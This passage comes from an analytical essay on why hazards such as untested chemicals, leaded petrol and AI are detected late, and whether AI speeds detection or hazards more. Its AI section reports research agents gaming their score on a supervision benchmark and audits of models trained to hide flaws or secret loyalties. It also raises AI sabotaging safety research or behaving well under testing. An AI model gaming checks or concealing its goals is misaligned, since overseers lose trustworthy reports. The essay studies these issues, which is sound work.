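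A hazard that killed everyone would also be missing from the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on that record will therefore underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. The paper mainly discusses natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens during some past period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. People who are alive afterwards and look back will find such a catastrophe in their past with probability

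PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

because nobody is left to look back on the histories in which everyone died. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. Survivors who took this for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, people would never find one in their past, however likely it had been.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) replies that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Imagine 100 planets on which a catastrophe that kills everyone has a 50 percent chance of happening each century, and 100 on which the chance is 1 percent. After ten centuries, about 90 of the safer planets will still have people on them, and probably none of the dangerous ones will. Someone alive on one of these planets by then should conclude that it is probably one of the safer ones.

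Thomas accepts that, for a given true risk, survivors tend to see too few catastrophes in their past. But he argues that the evidence from survival cancels this out, so a long historical record is a fair guide to the risk.

Thomas argues that the fact that anyone is alive to study the past can be evidence about how dangerous it was, even though nobody could have observed their own extinction. Survival might seem uninformative, just as a catch of large fish seems to reveal nothing about small ones if the net has six-inch holes. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are large. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish.

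Thomas's reply seems right, because Ćirković and colleagues treat *P* as fixed, whereas real people have to infer it. But his conclusion requires a long record, and the record for any modern technology is short. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. At a risk of 5 percent a year, the chance of this would have been less than 2 percent, so the true risk was probably lower. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 44 percent, so the record is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

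### Untested chemicals

Hazards that nobody has detected may far outnumber those that nobody could survive. Industrial chemicals give some idea of how many undetected hazards there could be. *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?* cites a survey that found companies in 19 countries and regions had registered about 350,000 substances over 30 to 40 years. The United States adds about 700 new substances to its inventory each year. More than 42,000 are in use there, and regulators have never evaluated the vast majority of them, according to *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public’s health*.

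Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues argue in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022) that companies produce and release new substances faster than anyone can assess and monitor them. They conclude that humanity has crossed a planetary boundary, a limit beyond which human activity may destabilise the Earth's natural systems. Kunnas objects in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”* (2022) that they have not shown where this boundary is. He thinks they have found the limit of society's ability to screen chemicals, although people have probably crossed the planetary boundary too.

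Other researchers later set the boundary at zero, meaning that the world would be safe only if it contained no such substances that scientists had not fully assessed. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, call this unattainable and undesirable because people depend on many of these products. They would accept some uncertainty and track production, build-up in the environment and effects on living things. But they agree that a substance can spread around the world long before anyone detects it or understands what it does.

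Of Kunnas's limits, only the social one matters for the strong claim, because it concerns whether detection keeps up. Many of the untested chemicals may be harmless, so the size of the backlog isn't a count of hazards. If 1 percent of the 42,000 chemicals in American use were seriously harmful, there would be about 420 hazards, but nobody knows the true share. Companies make only about 4,600 chemicals in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. Scientists could reduce the danger a good deal by testing the most widely used and most suspicious chemicals first, perhaps using AI to predict toxicity.

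Academic research on chemicals has not followed regulators' priorities. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean counted how often chemicals appeared in 78 environmental and toxicology journals from 2000 to 2009. Lead appeared in 8,926 articles. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that American regulators considered a priority for testing appeared in only 352 articles combined, and five of them never appeared. Interest did not increase after the regulators published their list. Grandjean blames this partly on scientists' habit of repeating studies until a conclusion is beyond doubt.

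PFAS are a large family of man-made chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Like CFCs, they are useful partly because they are so stable, which also makes many of them last a very long time in the environment. Companies had used them for decades, but the most common member of the family appeared in only 271 of the articles Grandjean counted, about one for every 33 on lead. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (2022) argues that too little is known about many new substances to set a single limit for them all. It proposes a separate limit for PFAS and concludes that the world has already exceeded it.

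### How common are false alarms?

More testing would also produce more false alarms, and some critics of regulation think these are already common. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. They accepted only four:

- **Corn blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as bad as the year before.
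- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and the programme led to some deaths.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in humans.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although the World Health Organization found it safe in 1981 at the doses it reviewed.

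Two of these were fears about natural diseases, which leaves only saccharin and irradiation as false alarms about a technology. Animal tests avoid the problem of latency because they don't require waiting for people to fall ill, but the saccharin case shows that they can give a false warning.

The count is so low partly because of the definition. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk was not real. The first condition excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, and large studies found no link, but no government had restricted the vaccine. Sagan's mistaken warning about smoke from Kuwait would not count either.

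The second condition excludes about a third of the 88 cases because the evidence on them was still uncertain. Proof that something is harmless is rare. The WHO's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner placed mobile phones among the uncertain cases because few studies had covered more than ten years of use. If regulators had acted in all the uncertain cases and half eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to nearly 20.

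Hansen and Tickner judged another third of the cases to be real risks, but a real risk may still be smaller than people feared. Wildavsky had argued that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests. A government assessment in 1996 found that acid rain was harming some sensitive forests in the eastern mountains but was not known to be harming most forests. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed acid rain as a real risk. Someone asking whether the alarm had been exaggerated could conclude from the same assessment that it had.

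In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the researchers called many risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. He says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions, such as how much contaminated soil children swallow, as facts, took uncertain statistical links as proof of cause, and counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. He argues that with such criteria they could have missed false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that true false alarms are few.

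Even if all 88 classifications were correct, 4 out of 88 would not be the rate at which warnings prove false, because most of the cases came from a few books and articles whose authors were looking for false alarms. The figure measures how often those authors' examples met a strict definition. To find the rate for warnings in general, researchers would have to list every warning or regulation from some period and see how each turned out. Bans would make this difficult, because once a product is off the market, nobody can study its users to learn whether it was safe.

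## Whether AI will speed up detection more than it speeds up hazards

AI can help people do research faster, but it can also help them invent and spread new products faster. Neither effect changes how long a harm takes to develop in the body or the atmosphere. When that delay is long, faster spread can easily outweigh faster research.

### A simple model of exposure

A rough illustration, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose that exposure to a hazard grows at a steady rate *g*, and that people detect the hazard after a latency *L* plus a research time *R*. By then, exposure has grown by a factor of

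e^(g × (L + R))

If *g* is 0.2 a year, the latency is 20 years and the research takes 10 years, the factor is e^6, or about 403. If AI doubles the growth rate and makes research ten times as fast, people detect the hazard after 21 years instead of 30, but the factor rises to e^8.4, or about 4,450, so about eleven times as much exposure has built up by the time they detect it.

Without any latency, the same changes help a great deal. The factor falls from e^2, or 7.4, to e^0.4, or 1.5.

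In the first example, even instant research would not have been enough, because 20 years of the faster growth multiplies exposure by nearly 3,000. When the growth rate doubles, the lag has to halve to keep exposure at detection the same. Faster research can achieve this only if research originally took up at least half of the lag. That was not true of cigarettes, where most of the lag was latency, but it could be true of software flaws, which have almost no latency.

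The model leaves out saturation, the point at which everyone uses a product and exposure stops growing. If 1 percent of a population uses it at first, everyone uses it after 23 years at the slower growth rate and after 11.5 years at the faster one. In either case, the average person has had about 12 years of exposure by the time of detection. With saturation included, AI makes almost no difference to the harm, instead of making it eleven times worse.

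The model also leaves out that more users mean more victims, which can make a harm easier to notice. And it assumes that people have to wait for victims. Predicting the harm from a molecule's structure, or finding it in an animal test, can avoid most of the latency. AI would probably do more good by replacing the wait in this way than by speeding up the analysis afterwards.

### What economists assume about learning

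Economists have studied how quickly a society should adopt a risky technology while it is still learning about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

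In their example, people start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to

0.2 × e^(−1) / (0.2 × e^(−1) + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that half of the industries could not stop using the technology once they had adopted it, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The best policy is then to spread adoption over about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Companies left to decide for themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

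People in this model learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption, though they accept that early use might also teach something. The model also fits the hazards in this history poorly because it assumes that a disaster is obvious when it happens. Years without a known disaster are reassuring only if people would have noticed the harm. In 1943, after 20 years of leaded petrol, a planner who followed the model would have become more confident that the petrol was safe.

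Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology and are more likely to discover it when more of them use it. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30 percent chance it also does harm of 4 in each, and that people value the second period at 0.9 of the first. The expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But if everyone uses AI in that period, they learn whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43, so using AI is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

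If people cannot stop, they expect to lose 0.2 in both periods, and the gain of 0.43 becomes a loss of 0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, a planner who favours AI should adopt it more slowly in order to learn, and a planner who is only mildly against it may still gain from a small trial.

Gans does not think either kind of learning is always better. He suggests that laboratory tests work well for drugs and other physical products, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. AI has hazards of both kinds, such as agents that attack computer networks and chatbots that make delusions worse.

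The main difficulty with learning from use is timing. In Gans's model, the harm can show up by the end of the first period, before people decide what to do in the second. For cigarettes, the first period would have lasted decades. A product that spreads as fast as ChatGPT could expose a large share of humanity before the second period began. Gans also focuses mainly on harms that people could live through and correct, such as job losses and misinformation.

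*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether developers may release an AI system immediately or must try it out in a limited setting, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The trial helps only if it measures the right thing, which OpenAI's small trial of its flattering update did not.

### Whether growth makes people safer

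In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that if safer technology lies ahead, reaching it faster reduces the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose that at some level of technology there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A society that spends 50 years at that level runs a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If it gets through in 25 years, the risk is 22 percent. If it stays there forever, a catastrophe will eventually happen.

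They give an economic reason to expect that the future will be safer. As people grow richer, another luxury means less to them and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. With one simple choice of numbers in their model,

hazard ∝ A × x²

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after paying for safety. Suppose technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety. Then x falls to one half, people consume as much as before, and the hazard is 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level. The hazard may therefore rise while a society is fairly poor and fall once it is rich.

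There is some evidence that societies spend more on reducing hazards as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending on health care and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people already knew about disease and global warming when they spent this money. However rich a society is, it will not pay to remove a hazard that nobody has detected, and the United States, the richest country in the world, spent almost nothing for decades on independent research into leaded petrol.

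Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their argument to cases where all technologies speed up together, including those that provide safety. They give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Much of the argument also depends on governments choosing good policies. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise the further problem that an AI's values may become fixed before people understand the risk, so that the safety measures never come.

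The argument is weaker, too, if the danger comes from each new step instead of from living with the technology people already have. For a given stretch of progress, the total risk is then proportional to

(speed of progress)^(ζ − 1)

where ζ describes how sharply the yearly risk rises with speed. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If it is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value open. Slow detection is a reason to think it is above 1, because people in a hurry take the next step before they have learned what the last one did. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may be high.

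In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. He models an AI company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit without falling too far behind schedule. He takes his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If they used all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

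The schedule in this scenario allows 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the company could not meet both conditions. A regulator would have to set the rules without knowing which case was true.

### Using AI to make AI safer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can already control to make the next generation safer. He wants the second loop either to outpace the first or to restrain it.

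Carlsmith thinks AI could improve people's ability to make AI safe, evaluate its risks and hold back when necessary. Evaluating risks is the closest of these to detection. AI could design and run tests, check a company's argument that a system is safe, and help create deliberately flawed models for researchers to study. Carlsmith is also hopeful about forecasting, because people can score predictions and use the scores to train a better forecaster.

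Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot," a period when AI can help enormously with safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. Slowing down then would improve safety more than slowing down earlier, but it would also be riskier. He admits that people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to slow down just before AI becomes too dangerous.

Critics can object that it is much harder to tell whether safety research has worked than whether an AI has become more capable. A company can easily see gains in capability when a program runs faster or a model passes a harder test. But a safety report that finds no danger looks the same whether the danger is absent or the researchers missed it. An AI with aims of its own could also sabotage the research, or behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

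Carlsmith shares these worries. He lists failures to evaluate the AI's work, deliberate sabotage, and a shortage of time and political will among the most serious. But he argues that refusing AI's help would leave safety researchers working by hand while everyone else used AI. In a sequel, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he concludes that people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work, but should not rely on it so heavily that they give up on restraint. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, though he says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

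### Knowledge that is itself dangerous

Nielsen doubts that the useful and dangerous parts of knowledge can be separated. One of his examples is Evo 2, an AI model of biology trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model is very bad at producing viruses that infect people. But they released the model openly, and anyone could probably undo the precaution by training it on the missing viruses. Gene therapists have a good reason to do this, because they use such viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Knowledge of how a virus evades the immune system can help someone treat a patient or start an epidemic.

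He also argues that defence does not automatically keep pace with discovery. Protecting a whole society usually requires new rules, buildings and habits, and institutions change slowly. In 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The country improved its buildings, alarms and fire services because nobody can make a match that lights only harmless fires. Software has a similar problem, since AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

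An optimist can reply that deep understanding also reveals some dangers before anyone can create them. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody yet knows how to make them. A capable AI might give many more warnings of this kind. But Szilard's foresight did not prevent the bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first, so he urged the American government to act.

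Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to speed up science greatly, but he notes that scientists cannot work everything out from first principles. Some facts also take a long time to observe, which slows the discovery of harms but need not slow the spread of a product that already works.

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme possibility, the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis, quoted in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something terrible, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.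 Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain protected by a thin coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. A chemist with a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants are safe only while they know too little chemistry to do this, and whoever detects the hazard also learns how to cause it.

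Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. Its opponents can point out that nature has tried countless combinations of matter over billions of years without destroying life. Nielsen thinks this is only moderately reassuring, because chance explores a tiny fraction of the possibilities and a knowledgeable scientist can search deliberately. A stronger objection is that the remedy could be a catastrophe of its own, because governments would need the power to watch everyone closely in order to stop every dangerous individual.

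Bostrom also proposed a less drastic policy, differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and disease sensors arrive before engineered epidemics. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything. Buterin's "d/acc" programme, which favours defensive and decentralised technology, is similar.

It is often unclear which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which protects the country that has it but may tempt that country to strike first. Some people think cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere would be protective, while others fear it would disrupt the Indian monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with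 the dangers of nanotechnology, which worried people more at the time.

Still, the idea works reasonably well for familiar technology. Nielsen accepts flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft design as clear cases. Instruments that detect hazards are often good candidates too, especially those that monitor the air or track disease. But a tool that finds software flaws also helps attackers, so detection is not always protective.

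### AI as a safety researcher

In September 2026 OpenAI described how its researchers use AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August the agents took on longer and more complex work and their success rates generally rose, though they still did little high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

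These figures mostly measure general research ability. Monitoring is the closest to detection, but an agent that watches a training run usually has some idea what a fault looks like, whereas nobody had told Patterson to look for lead pollution. Deciding what deserves attention is part of planning, which OpenAI's agents seldom did. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers from faster AI development and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

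Anthropic tested AI on a problem in safety research itself in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so researchers study whether a weak model can train a stronger one. They measure success as

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is what the strong model would score if it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers worked for a week and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent after about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of some $18,000.

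This was real research, but the agents could repeatedly check their score on the problem, and some of them found ways to raise it without solving the problem. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its full-sized models, the method produced no significant improvement. The experiment shows that AI can make rapid progress on a safety problem once people have defined a way to score it, which they can rarely do for a hazard that nobody has noticed.

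Auditing experiments test detection more directly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a hidden flaw into a model and gave the model to an AI agent to audit. A single agent identified the flaw in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so in 42 percent. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the models would not admit to when asked. The auditing agent did best with tools that helped it try many different prompts. Some tools that had worked well in separate tests helped it little.

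These experiments measure how well people or tools find hazards that someone had already thought of and planted. Real hazards can be harder to find, as Anthropic learned with Mythos 5.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues checked how closely language models' scores on various safety tests followed their general ability. They measured general ability by combining each model's scores on several tests into one number, and did this for dozens of models. Some tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge had correlations of about 0.8 with that number. A company could do better on these tests just by building a more capable model, and then present the result as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. On other safety tests, more capable models did worse. For example, they knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

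Later tests of what models do, rather than what they know, show a less regular pattern. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, OpenAI's models attacked more often as they grew more capable, but Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, so these exercises do not measure ability alone.

### Predicting harm in advance

AI could shorten the lag most by predicting harms before anyone is exposed. Toxicologists have worked on this for years. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues trained a program on a very large number of past safety tests. It predicted nine kinds of hazard, many of them short-term effects such as skin irritation and acute poisoning. Its predictions were 87 percent accurate on average, while repeating an animal test gave the same answer about 81 percent of the time.

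A program that is 87 percent accurate can help decide which chemicals to test first, but not which are safe. Suppose that 420 of the 42,000 chemicals in American use are seriously harmful, and that the program is right 87 percent of the time about both harmful and harmless ones. It would flag 365 of the harmful chemicals and miss 55. It would also flag about 5,400 harmless ones, so only about 6 percent of the flagged chemicals would be harmful. Laboratories could still begin with about 5,800 chemicals instead of 42,000.

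Progress in predicting toxicity has been slower than in AI generally. In 2014 the US government challenged researchers to predict how thousands of chemicals would behave in 12 laboratory tests, and a neural network called DeepTox won. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025), Antonia Ebner and colleagues compared newer methods with DeepTox on the original data. DeepTox was still among the best, and they concluded that it was unclear whether toxicity prediction had improved substantially in a decade. The field may lack new measurements of what chemicals do to living things, and more capable language models do not produce these.

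This kind of AI looks for hazards, but only those that an existing test can show. CFCs, for example, would easily have passed a toxicity test. A program that predicted how long chemicals last in the air might have flagged their persistence, but someone would still have had to ask what happened to the gas in the stratosphere.

Forecasting is a broader ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores the probabilities that people and language models give to future events, once the outcomes are known. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they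 kept improving at the same rate.

Better forecasts could help a regulator estimate how fast a product will spread, or whether a disputed study will hold up when others repeat it. But forecasters, human or AI, improve by learning which of their answers were wrong. Most forecasting questions resolve within months, while a prediction about a disease that appears after 20 years can't be checked until then. Somebody also has to think of the question. In 1980 nobody thought to ask whether ozone over Halley Bay would fall by a third, though a good forecaster might have given sensible odds.
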